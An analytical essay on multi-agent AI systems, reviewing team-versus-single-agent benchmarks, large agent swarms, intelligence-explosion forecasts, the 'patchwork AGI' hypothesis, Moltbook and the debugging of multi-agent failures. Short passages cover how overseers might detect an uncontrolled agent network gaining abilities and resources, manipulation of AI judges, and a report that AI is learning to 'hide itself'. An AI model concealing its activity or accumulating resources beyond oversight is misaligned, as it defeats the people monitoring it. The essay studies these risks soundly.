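Kim and colleagues used the same prompts and tools in every design. To equalise computation, they fixed the total number of reasoning steps, so each member of a team got a small share and the single agent got proportionally more rounds. The budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

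The teams and single agents were not matched exactly on compute. Kim and colleagues also report that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens per success as single agents, although the two succeeded about equally often overall. This implies that the teams used more tokens in total, which is inconsistent with a fixed budget for all tokens. Perhaps the budget covers the agents' reasoning but not all of their messages, in which case the comparison slightly favours the teams. It is still much closer to an equal-compute test than most comparisons.

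### Which tasks gained and which lost

The results differ enormously between tasks. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent, so +81% means the success rate rose from 35% to 63%.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding obscure facts on the web | 32% | 0% | −35% |
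| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | −1% | −11% |

Teams of peers did about as well as centralised ones on finance and slightly better on web search (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, using a team had almost no effect (−0.3%).

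The records of individual runs explain the two extremes. A question about a merger involves regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations. A single agent looked into these one after another and ran out of steps before it got far with any of them. A centralised team gave each to a different agent, and the orchestrator combined the findings. In PlanCraft, making a stone wall takes three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone onto the crafting grid, and craft. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third do the crafting. Messages between the agents used up the budget they needed for thinking.

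A sensible manager would have given the whole job to one agent, but the study fixed the design of each run in advance. The PlanCraft figures therefore mostly measure the harm from splitting up the job. They don't show that a team free to choose how to divide the work would do worse than its best member.

Every member of these teams ran on the same model as the single agent, so the teams pass the best-member test on the finance tasks. They also pass the equal-compute test there, at least with compute matched the way Kim and colleagues did it. On PlanCraft and the software bugs, every team design fails both tests.

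Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on web search. With an orchestrator, the mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the strong model. In teams of peers, mixing added two points, mostly because of the stronger member. Groups seem to lose more from including weaker agents than they gain from variety.

### Why the gains fade as the single agent improves

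An agent that succeeds 35% of the time leaves a team 65% of the tasks to rescue. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time leaves only 10%, while coordination takes just as much effort. To estimate where the balance tips, Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 configurations. In that model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, more agents tend to help, and above it they tend to hurt.

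The evidence for this threshold is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They tested nine models on only six benchmarks, and different models' results on the same benchmark aren't independent evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, the term that makes the gains fade was no longer statistically significant. They say their finding survived the check, but the term that remained significant was a different one, which means only that tasks that suit a single agent also suit teams. The benchmarks also don't fit the threshold neatly, since single agents scored below 45% on three of them but teams made a large gain on only one of those three.

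The 45% threshold fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the tests on software bugs and command-line jobs. But each combination used only 20 tasks, so a single success rate could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. The exact threshold could change with the next benchmark, although the idea that a better agent has less to gain from help is hard to dispute.

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine with two of Google's models. The older and weaker one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. Centralised teams running on Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. One reason is that conversation grows faster than the team. Over the designs they tested, the total number of turns roughly followed

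T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, whereas a single agent needed seven. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left to reason with once there are more than three or four. With 4,800 tokens to share, that is unsurprising. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a run in which each agent had about 13 million on average.

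Newer models could change these results in either direction. If a single GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 now does well on financial analysis, a team may add little. But OpenAI now trains its agents to work with each other, which could reduce the overhead of coordination. Repeating the study with such models would be more useful than analyzing the old results further.

### What an orchestrator's checks are worth

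Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for peers, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in their traces. Independent teams couldn't have given 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed 53% of the time. The difference in failed tasks is modest, with centralised teams failing 54% of the time and independent teams 63%.

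Checking catches mistakes. In a centralised team, an orchestrator compares the agents' results before combining them, and peers can challenge each other. Designs with some form of checking made 23% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31% fewer on finance, where a wrong number is easy to spot. Centralised teams were best at avoiding contradictions and remembering facts they had already established. Hybrid teams had the most ways to check a result, but 12% of their errors were coordination failures, compared with 2% in centralised teams.

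An orchestrator removes errors, but on most tasks the effort of coordinating cancels out the team's gains. The independent teams are also an unusually weak comparison because they had no way to choose between conflicting answers, and even a simple vote might have done better.

### Anthropic's research team

Some of the best results for teams come from systems that weren't held to the same budget as a single agent. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a feature in which one agent plans a search and starts others to investigate different parts of it. A team with Claude Opus 4 leading and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 searching beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's own test of research questions. When asked to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found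 the answers, while the single agent searched one at a time and failed.

Parallel work also cut the time spent on complex questions by up to 90%. Willison (2025), a programmer, had seen little reason to run several prompts when one good prompt would do, but he wrote that the post had changed his mind.

The team passes the best-member test because it beat its own strongest member. The size of the gain is hard to interpret, because a 90% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 45% to 86%. The comparison also wasn't an equal-compute test. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams about fifteen times as many, so a team used almost four times as many as one agent.

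Anthropic attributes the success mainly to this extra token use. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a web search test related to the one Kim and colleagues used, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. On Kim and colleagues' version, with roughly equal budgets, a centralised team did no better than a single agent. The two tests of teams differ, but together they suggest that most of Anthropic's gain came from more searching, and that the team was a convenient way to do it.

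However, the convenience of using several agents can matter a lot. At the time, Anthropic's system cut off an agent's text at 200,000 tokens, so one agent couldn't simply have read four times as much. Separate agents each had their own context window and sent back only what was important. A newer model with a larger window might have less need for separate agents. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

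### Teams that write software

Anthropic warned in the same post that most coding tasks were a poor fit for teams, because they had fewer parts that agents could work on at the same time, and agents were not yet good at delegating. In Kim and colleagues' tests on software bugs, all four team designs scored between 2% and 15% below the single agent, which fits this warning. But a large program with well-separated parts should be easier to divide than a single bug fix, so neither the warning nor the tests rule out gains from large coding teams.

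By September 2026, companies were selling teams of agents anyway. *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%* (林, 2026), a Chinese report, describes OpenAI's launch of "Dots", agents that work around the clock and can pass programming tasks to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI also gave developers tools for controlling several agents at once, and it wants Dots to form their own teams.

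OpenAI has published a more useful comparison for GPT-5.6, which has an optional "Ultra" mode that uses four agents by default. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said in an interview that four agents finish some benchmarks in half the time one agent needs (程, 2026, *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜*, a Chinese translation). Since four agents each work for half as long, the customer pays twice as much for an answer that arrives twice as fast. With 16 agents the pattern is similar but slightly less efficient.

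This fails the equal-compute test, because the single agent reaches the same result with half the computation. The team can still pass the best-member test if it gets further before a deadline than any one agent could. Brown expects the gain to depend heavily on the task. Web research can be split up very well and mathematics fairly well, but 10,000 agents would probably be no better at writing a novel than 10,000 people.

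### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest disclosed team, of 10,000 agents, worked on mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. This question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that such a flow can break down, together with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Patel (2026), in the original interview, *Noam Brown*, compares this with one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years.

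OpenAI gave the agents very little structure. Any agent could message any other, and the text appeared directly in the recipient's context. Brown contrasts this with the usual design, in which two agents with similar tasks often can't talk, and one that doesn't understand its instructions has to guess or stop work. In an exchange that 程 includes, one agent announced an answer and another objected that it had found a different one. They went through the reasoning together until one changed its answer and told the others. In Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, an orchestrator did this kind of checking.

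Brown gives the multi-agent system less than 10% of the credit for this success and says the main reason was a very capable general model. He also points out that OpenAI hadn't tried the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how long one would have taken. We therefore can't tell from this run whether the team would pass the best-member test or the equal-compute test.

On some of OpenAI's benchmarks, going from one agent to four doubled the speed. If every further fourfold increase did the same, 10,000 agents would be about 100 times as fast as one and use about 100 times as many tokens. A single agent would then have needed about a year and 1.3 billion tokens to produce the proof that the team delivered in under four days, so the team would have failed the equal-compute test by a wide margin. But no one has shown that the pattern holds for 10,000 agents, or that one agent could have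 kept a year of work organized.

Brown's 10% is also hard to interpret, because the model's strength and the number of copies may both have been necessary, so the credit can't be divided neatly between them. Ten thousand copies of a weak model would presumably have failed, and one copy of the strong model might still be working on the problem. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had benefited from leaked details of their research. The proof is correct either way, but if the agents started from other people's ideas, the run is weaker evidence of what such a group can discover by itself.

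### Naam's case that agents buy speed

In October 2026, the futurist Naam made the most direct argument against the idea that large numbers of agents could produce superintelligence. He grants that extra agents bring speed, but argues that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that even a billion copies of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

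He criticizes the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. One of his main figures comes from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held at every scale, doubling the tokens would increase the number of experiments by about 7%.

The figure shows that much more AI activity can produce only a little more research, but it doesn't measure what teams of agents achieve. Some of those tokens may have gone into longer reasoning by single agents or into routine coding. Experiments also need chips, and a laboratory with a limited supply can't run 124 times as many experiments, however well its agents cooperate. A count of experiments also doesn't show whether the agents chose better ones.

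Naam also compares the gains from adding agents in experiments with the gains in economic models that predict an intelligence explosion. He counts the gain from using ten agents instead of one as one unit, then uses that unit to measure the further gains at 100 agents and at a billion. The gains soon level off in experiments with real agents but keep growing in the economic models. By a billion agents, the two differ by orders of magnitude.

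However, nobody has run a controlled test with anything close to a billion agents. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine, and OpenAI's published comparison went up to about 16. Naam acknowledges that he has less data than he would like and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the results. The economist Noah Smith, who reposted Naam's essay, isn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the models inside them keep improving so quickly.

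Brown's account challenges Naam's distinction between speed and ability. Brown told Patel that models do better on basically any reasoning benchmark when they think for longer, but that no one wants to wait three years for an answer. Several agents can do some of that thinking in parallel. A group that solves in a month what would take one agent ten years has gained an ability that people care about. Naam's distinction holds up better for problems on which a model makes no progress however long it thinks, because adding more agents of the same kind wouldn't solve them.

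### Where the forecasts part

The strongest case against Naam's conclusion is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers, their measure of research effort, has grown. The software has probably improved faster. They infer that progress would speed up once AI can do all the research, and that much more advanced systems could follow within months, even without more chips.

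The reasoning depends on a feedback loop. Suppose each doubling of research effort makes software 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, who make software about 2.7 times as efficient in the next round, so each round brings a larger gain than the last. If a doubling of effort made software only 1.7 times as efficient, the next round would make it only about 1.5 times as efficient, and the loop would gradually weaken. Naam tentatively estimates that the real loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

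Brown accepts that AI will speed up AI research but doesn't expect the research to become 100 times faster overnight. Mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, he says, whereas AI researchers have to train models and wait for the results, often one experiment after another. According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己”*, another Chinese report on the interview, Brown would consider a threefold speed-up enormous but can't rule out 50% or tenfold. He has been too cautious before, when he expected the Millennium Problems to last until about 2028.

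In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) traces the differences between these forecasts to how much faster research goes when many more researchers work on it at the same time. If you double everything in a factory, you can at least make twice as many robots, but if you double the number of researchers, they may just make the same discovery twice. And however many engineers join a robot factory today, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because finding, installing and testing improvements takes time.

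Neither Forethought's historical data nor the data from small AI teams can settle this. The number of human researchers grew over years, which gave them time to develop new tools and ways of working together, whereas an AI company might multiply its researchers a thousandfold in a few months. Agents may also soon have much better ways to coordinate than those small teams had. Trammell thinks the switch from people to AI could itself bring a large one-time improvement, because new agents can start with everything their predecessors knew. But copies also share biases. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

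In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly people and AI get better at dividing up research. If their ability to do so keeps pace with the growing number of AI researchers, the feedback loop works as Forethought describes. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but is slower. If it improves even more slowly, research may speed up but not keep accelerating.

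Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT cheaper to train, and comparing their progress after the same amount of time. Brown suggests using groups of 64, 128 and 256 agents, since a full set of comparisons with 10,000 would cost too much. If 256 agents got hardly any further in a week than 64 did, that would support Naam's view of current agents. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with better models and coordination tools, because Forethought's forecast depends on how quickly the maximum useful team size grows.

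## Whether a general intelligence could form without a designer

In those experiments, a designer chose each team's members, gave them a common task and usually decided how they would work together. In the patchwork AGI hypothesis, general intelligence first appears in a network that nobody put together for a purpose. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about this than about a modular AGI that a company builds deliberately. The company could test its system and add safeguards along the way, but nobody has that opportunity with a network that grows out of thousands of separate business decisions.

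### From gaps in single models to a general network

A system that could do any task people routinely do would need perception, memory, reasoning, creativity and many other abilities. Tomašev and colleagues saw no single model that came close to having them all. A model might reason like a doctoral student on one problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. But different agents have different gaps, so one agent can often do a task that another can't.

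Tomašev and colleagues think specialist models could keep their price advantage even if the best general models became much cheaper, because a custom model might still cost slightly less. An agent that lacks a skill can then use a standard such as A2A to request help from another agent or pay for it.

Finally, the network has to get better at deciding which agent does what. A new orchestrator, added by people or by an automated process, could make this happen, but Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could also form without one. They describe the result as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity, in which a mature economy of agents can together handle whatever people need. Eric Drexler proposed something similar in 2019, with superintelligent abilities coming from many limited AI services.

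A general intelligence could form gradually, or suddenly if a better orchestrator combined the agents' existing skills. The size of any sudden jump would be limited by how much of the agents' ability is unused. In Chen's tests of 15 models, a perfect dispatcher would have scored only about four points more than the best single model, which leaves little room for a jump. But those tests don't cover jobs that several agents complete together, where more ability could be unused.

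### Whether better models make a patchwork unnecessary

Tomašev and colleagues supported the first step by writing that most models had a "time horizon" of less than three hours on software tasks, a figure that is now far out of date. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. Its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

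A model with a horizon of 16 hours can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 16 hours. METR explains that the tasks used to measure horizons come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most real work. Abilities are also uneven within those fields. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed about another third. An agent that failed at different tasks could have helped it.

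METR also leaves out work that is long only because there is a lot of it. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. This kind of work would be the hardest to split among a loose network of specialists, and single models have become much better at it.

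AI agents seem less capable in real workplaces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives more than 26 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may arise because the extrapolation converts scores on a different index into hours. Naam also notes that some of the tasks at OpenAI and Google may have been impossible for anyone. But the shorter workplace horizons fit METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

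Single agents therefore still have gaps, and a group of agents can only cover them if different agents have different gaps. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made great progress in mathematics and coding by rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, but this method is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. If every model is weak at judgement for the same reason, no agent in the group can make up for the others' weakness.

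Another weakness of the argument from price is that it explains why a network of specialists would exist, but not why the network could do anything that the most expensive model can't. If one general model can do every job, and specialists do the same jobs for less, then general intelligence appeared first in the model and the network only saves money.

The hypothesis is that the network will become general before any of its members does. Better models improve the network by making its members more capable, but they also leave fewer gaps in ability for the network to fill. Progress in 2026 makes it more likely that a single model will become general first, at least for work with checkable answers. Even then, it would remain an open question whether a network of general agents could become superintelligent.

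### The people in the network

People could supply any ability the models all lack. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this risks making the idea trivial, since a network with enough capable people in it can obviously do what people do. For them, whether the network counts as a patchwork AGI depends on who is in charge. If a group of agents decided to develop a better battery, planned the experiments and paid a technician to mix the chemicals, the network would still count, in a weaker sense, because the agents set the goal and coordinated the work. It would not count if an engineer set the goal and threw out the bad ideas while agents searched the literature and wrote code.

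Most uses of agents today resemble the second case. People decide what is worth doing and judge the results, while agents do the narrower jobs. If METR's results on judgement are a fair guide, swapping the roles would be hard, because the agents would have to do the part of the work they are worst at.

Tomašev and colleagues are also not quite consistent about this. They write that in a mature agent economy the main human role would be to orchestrate and verify. But even the weaker definition requires the agents to coordinate the work, and they no longer do that if people orchestrate it. Such an economy might be enormously productive without being an artificial general intelligence.

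### The cost of hiring a stranger

A common message format lets agents hire each other, but hiring is only worthwhile if it saves more than it costs to arrange. Suppose a general agent can prepare a customs declaration for $5 and a specialist can do it for $2. Hiring the specialist saves $3, minus the cost of finding it, checking its work and covering the risk of a mistake. If both prices fall to a tenth, the saving is only 30 cents, and a check that costs a dollar would more than cancel it. Cheaper AI could therefore lead to less hiring between agents, unless the cost of checking falls at the same rate.

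Companies also have to reorganise before they benefit much from agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite electricity and information technology, where investment in reorganisation lowered measured productivity at first and raised it later. Slow reorganisation would keep the network sparse and so delay a patchwork AGI.

Trust is harder to establish when agents belong to different owners. A signed A2A card can show who owns an agent, but not whether it does good work. A program that pays automatically can confirm that a report arrived on time, but can't verify that the analysis is sound. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having an AI judge assess the work, but note that someone could manipulate the judge. Careful agents may also lose business, because safety checks make them slower and more expensive, and buyers who can't tell which agents are careful will choose the cheaper ones. The safeguards that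 Tomašev and colleagues propose, such as verified identities and deposits that dishonest agents forfeit, would help with some of these problems but would add costs.

Agents with different owners have no shared goal either. A market can function without one because each participant only has to respond to prices. But participants work on a problem only if somebody pays them to, and a hard problem usually needs someone to keep working on it after the first few attempts fail. An agent paid for each small job has little reason to do that.

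These difficulties mostly disappear inside a single company, where agents can share an owner, files and an aim. Such a group usually has a designer, though it may still organise itself in ways the designer never intended, as 1,200 OpenAI agents did in July 2026. The hypothesis is weakest for a network with nobody in charge, because cooperation is hardest there.

### A test on two million agents

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, is the nearest thing so far to a society of agents without a common task. It works like Reddit, except that its members are supposed to be AI agents. They run on software called OpenClaw, which wakes each agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. More than two million agents had joined by the time Li and colleagues used the site for their Superminds Test.

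Their method was to add "probing agents", accounts that looked like ordinary members but posted tasks with known answers. After posting a task, the probing agents did nothing to steer the discussion. There were three kinds of task, each testing something that the harder kind above it requires:

| What it tests | Task | Posts | Posts without a reply from other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning together | Very hard exam questions from many fields | 2,158 | 98.4% |
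| Combining information | School arithmetic, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% |
| Basic interaction | Reading the last number in a thread and posting the next | 50 | 70% |

Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7% of the exam questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 7.0%. On Moltbook, at least one comment contained the right answer for only four questions, or 0.19%. The gap exists mostly because only 35 questions received any comments. On those 35, the discussion as a whole produced three right answers, compared with five for GPT-5.2 alone and seven for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. Differences this small mean little, since in another part of the study GPT-5.2 alone got three of the same 35 questions right instead of five.

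Li and colleagues tested whether the discussions still contained useful ideas by removing any explicit answers and giving the remaining comments to nine models as hints. Three models did better with the hints, five did worse and one stayed the same. About three quarters of all the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many just praised the question.

The easier tasks are more informative. In one example, the question is how many points a basketball player called Ara scored over four years. One comment gives her games per year as 40 and another gives her points per game as 21, so the answer is 3,360. Agents could use what others had written but rarely did. Only ten of the 103 posts like this drew comments from other agents, although the agents who tried to solve the problem were right 11 times out of 12. They did worse on the counting task, where only six of 17 replies continued the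 count correctly and ten were spam or off topic.

Engagement was low across the site, not just on the probing posts. Conversations rarely went beyond one round of replies, and popular posts attracted more agents but did not lead to longer exchanges.

Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't produce collective intelligence, and their results support this well. The results are a weaker test of the patchwork hypothesis, which also requires complementary skills and a reason to cooperate. Moltbook's agents got no reward for answering each other, so it was arguably sensible for them to ignore a stranger's request to count in threes. Many of them also ran on the same few models, so they had few complementary skills. A fairer test would give the agents a directory of one another's skills and a reward for finishing jobs that need several agents.

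### How much of Moltbook was autonomous

Whether Moltbook shows what agents do by themselves is disputed. *Superminds Test* treats the site's agents as autonomous, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) says there are no human users in the loop. In the site's first days, agents seemed to confirm some dramatic predictions by founding a religion about crustaceans, "Crustafarianism", and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk spoke of "the very early stages of the singularity". Then the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed at the time, and the news site 404 Media reported that people could post directly as any agent.

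In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents from their owners. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will break the pattern. The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li counted anything below 0.5 as autonomous and anything above 1 as human-influenced.

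By this measure, 15.3% of the agents were autonomous, 54.8% were under human influence and the rest were unclear. The figures cover only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, out of almost 56,000. None of the six stories that made Moltbook famous, including Crustafarianism and the manifestos, started with a clearly autonomous agent. This is only weak evidence against autonomous behavior, because if 15.3% of agents are autonomous, six agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 37% of the time.

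The method is also open to doubt. An agent may post irregularly just because it finds little worth answering, and timing was not significantly related to the posts' content or to who owned the agents. Ning Li relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, which suggests that attentive owners brought theirs back first. But the share of regular posters was unusually high over the first few days, and Li gives a conflicting explanation for this, that scheduled agents returned before their owners did.

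Other evidence also points to human control. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on one day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Someone was almost certainly running the accounts with a script. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that people got around the site's checks to run spam campaigns. Some owners give their agents a lot of freedom and others very little. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records alone can't show how much of the activity came from people and how much from agents.

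The agents' social ties were weak, whoever was directing them. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received almost 97% of all upvotes. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether these patterns are a poor imitation of human social media or a different kind of social behaviour. Either way, there is little sign of agents building on one another's work. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Meta had acquired Moltbook.

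### How anyone would notice

A company can test a new model before release and should know by then what the model can do, but a network of agents has no release date. Agents join and leave all the time, and the network might become good at law in March and at chemistry in August without crossing any obvious threshold. Some abilities could stay hidden because no customer has asked for anything that requires them.

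Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also map which agents work together, to see whether some form stable, closely connected clusters ("intelligence cores"). A sudden improvement in problem-solving would be more alarming if the agents were also accumulating resources.

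The clusters are probably the least reliable of these signs. Moltbook's four busiest accounts were flooding the site with comments, and on such a map they would have looked like a tightly coordinated group. Agents can also copy themselves, or disappear and return under another name, so it is hard to tell whether a cluster has lasted.

Finished work would be better evidence. An investigator could collect several hundred difficult jobs that the network had completed in twenty unrelated fields, and give them to the best single agent with the same tools and as much computation. If that agent failed at most of them, and the people involved in the network's work had only done narrow tasks that agents assigned to them, the case for a patchwork AGI would be strong. The network would also have to succeed on new jobs of the same kinds, because when thousands of groups attempt difficult jobs, a few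 will succeed once by luck.

The investigator might not be able to get the records, though. When a job passes through five companies' agents, each company holds part of the job's history and may not want to show it to the others.

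## Why faults in a group of agents are hard to trace

To debug a program, an engineer has to reproduce the failure, find its cause, fix it, and confirm that the fix works. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the engineer can repeat the failure at will and pause the program partway through to inspect it. Failures in a group of agents are harder to reproduce because agents choose their words partly at random and may act in a different order each time. A mistake can also pass through many agents before anyone notices it, and some agents keep notes that affect how they respond to a fix.

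### A fault between two agents

The financial-report team can produce a wrong report even if every agent does its own job. Say the filing gives amounts in thousands of dollars, and agent C passes on revenue of 500,000 for this year and 400,000 for last year. Agent D reads these figures as dollars. D still gets the correct growth rate of 25%, because the units cancel. But D then divides this year's revenue by the company's 2,000 employees and gets $250 per employee instead of $250,000. Agent A then writes that the company has far too many staff.

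An engineer who tests the agents one at a time will find nothing wrong. C's test compares its figures with those printed in the filing, and they match. D's test has it divide two numbers, and it does so correctly. The fault is in the exchange between them, where C left out the unit and D assumed one. The team could fix this by having C convert its figures to dollars, having D ask for the unit, or adopting a message format that requires one.

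Ordinary software can fail in the same way. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported the effect of the thrusters in imperial units and another read the numbers as metric. That mismatch was consistent, whereas C might write "in thousands" after the figure in nine runs out of ten and leave it out in the tenth.

### Making the failure happen again

If a failure occurs in one run out of ten, an engineer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Many failures are more regular. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks, failed every time on 28, and had mixed results on only 45.

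Timing can also make a failure hard to repeat. Suppose B and D keep notes in the same file, and both open it at the same moment. B saves a correction. D then saves its own copy, which lacks the correction, and so erases B's work. If D had opened the file a second later, nothing would have gone wrong. An engineer who slows the agents down to watch them may never see the problem.

The obvious remedy is to save the state of the whole group and restart from there, but the new run can differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested how exact such a restart is in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program replaced the language model, so the model's own randomness played no part. They restored 24 saved states and compared each new run with the original. When tools failed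 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 runs differed from the original, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did.

The runs differed because the saved states left out how far the random number generator had got. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, all 24 runs matched. The mistake had been easy to miss because five copies of the same saved state matched each other every time, and only a comparison with the original run exposed it. None of the differences changed the final result in this test. But a real group of agents has many more things to save, including websites that change by themselves, and exact repetition may be impossible if the model runs on another company's servers.

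A failure may also be caused by something that happened in an earlier run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software, one after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each repair from a correct version of the software, but only 36.5% when they had to build on the results of earlier repairs. An engineer investigating a failure may therefore need to find an old edit made by an agent that no longer exists.

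### How many places there are to look

Long chains of hand-offs fail often even if each hand-off is very reliable. If a job needs 50 hand-offs and each works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

If a task passes through a chain of 50 hand-offs between agents, and each hand-off independently succeeds 99% of the time, about 40% of the runs fail. Testing the hand-offs separately may not reveal much, since an engineer who tries one of them 50 times has a 60% chance of seeing no failure. Raising the reliability of each hand-off to 99.9% would raise the chain's success rate to about 95%.

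If only one hand-off is broken, an engineer who could always tell whether the work so far was correct would need at most six checks to find it. The first check would be halfway along the chain, the second halfway along the faulty half, and so on. But it's often hard to tell whether the work so far is correct. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that a traditional program may stop with an error message where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently, and the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

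The fault may also involve several agents at once. Ten agents form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty subsets, including 45 pairs, and any of these could be at fault. Nobody would test them all, because the trace shows who wrote to whom and most failures probably involve only a few agents. But even testing each of the ten agents and 45 pairs 29 times would take 1,595 runs.

### How a mistake spreads

Whether a mistake stays small depends on how many agents read it and how many of them notice. Let k be the number of agents that each agent passes a false figure to, and c the probability that a reader catches it. On average, each agent that believes the figure then convinces

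k(1 − c)

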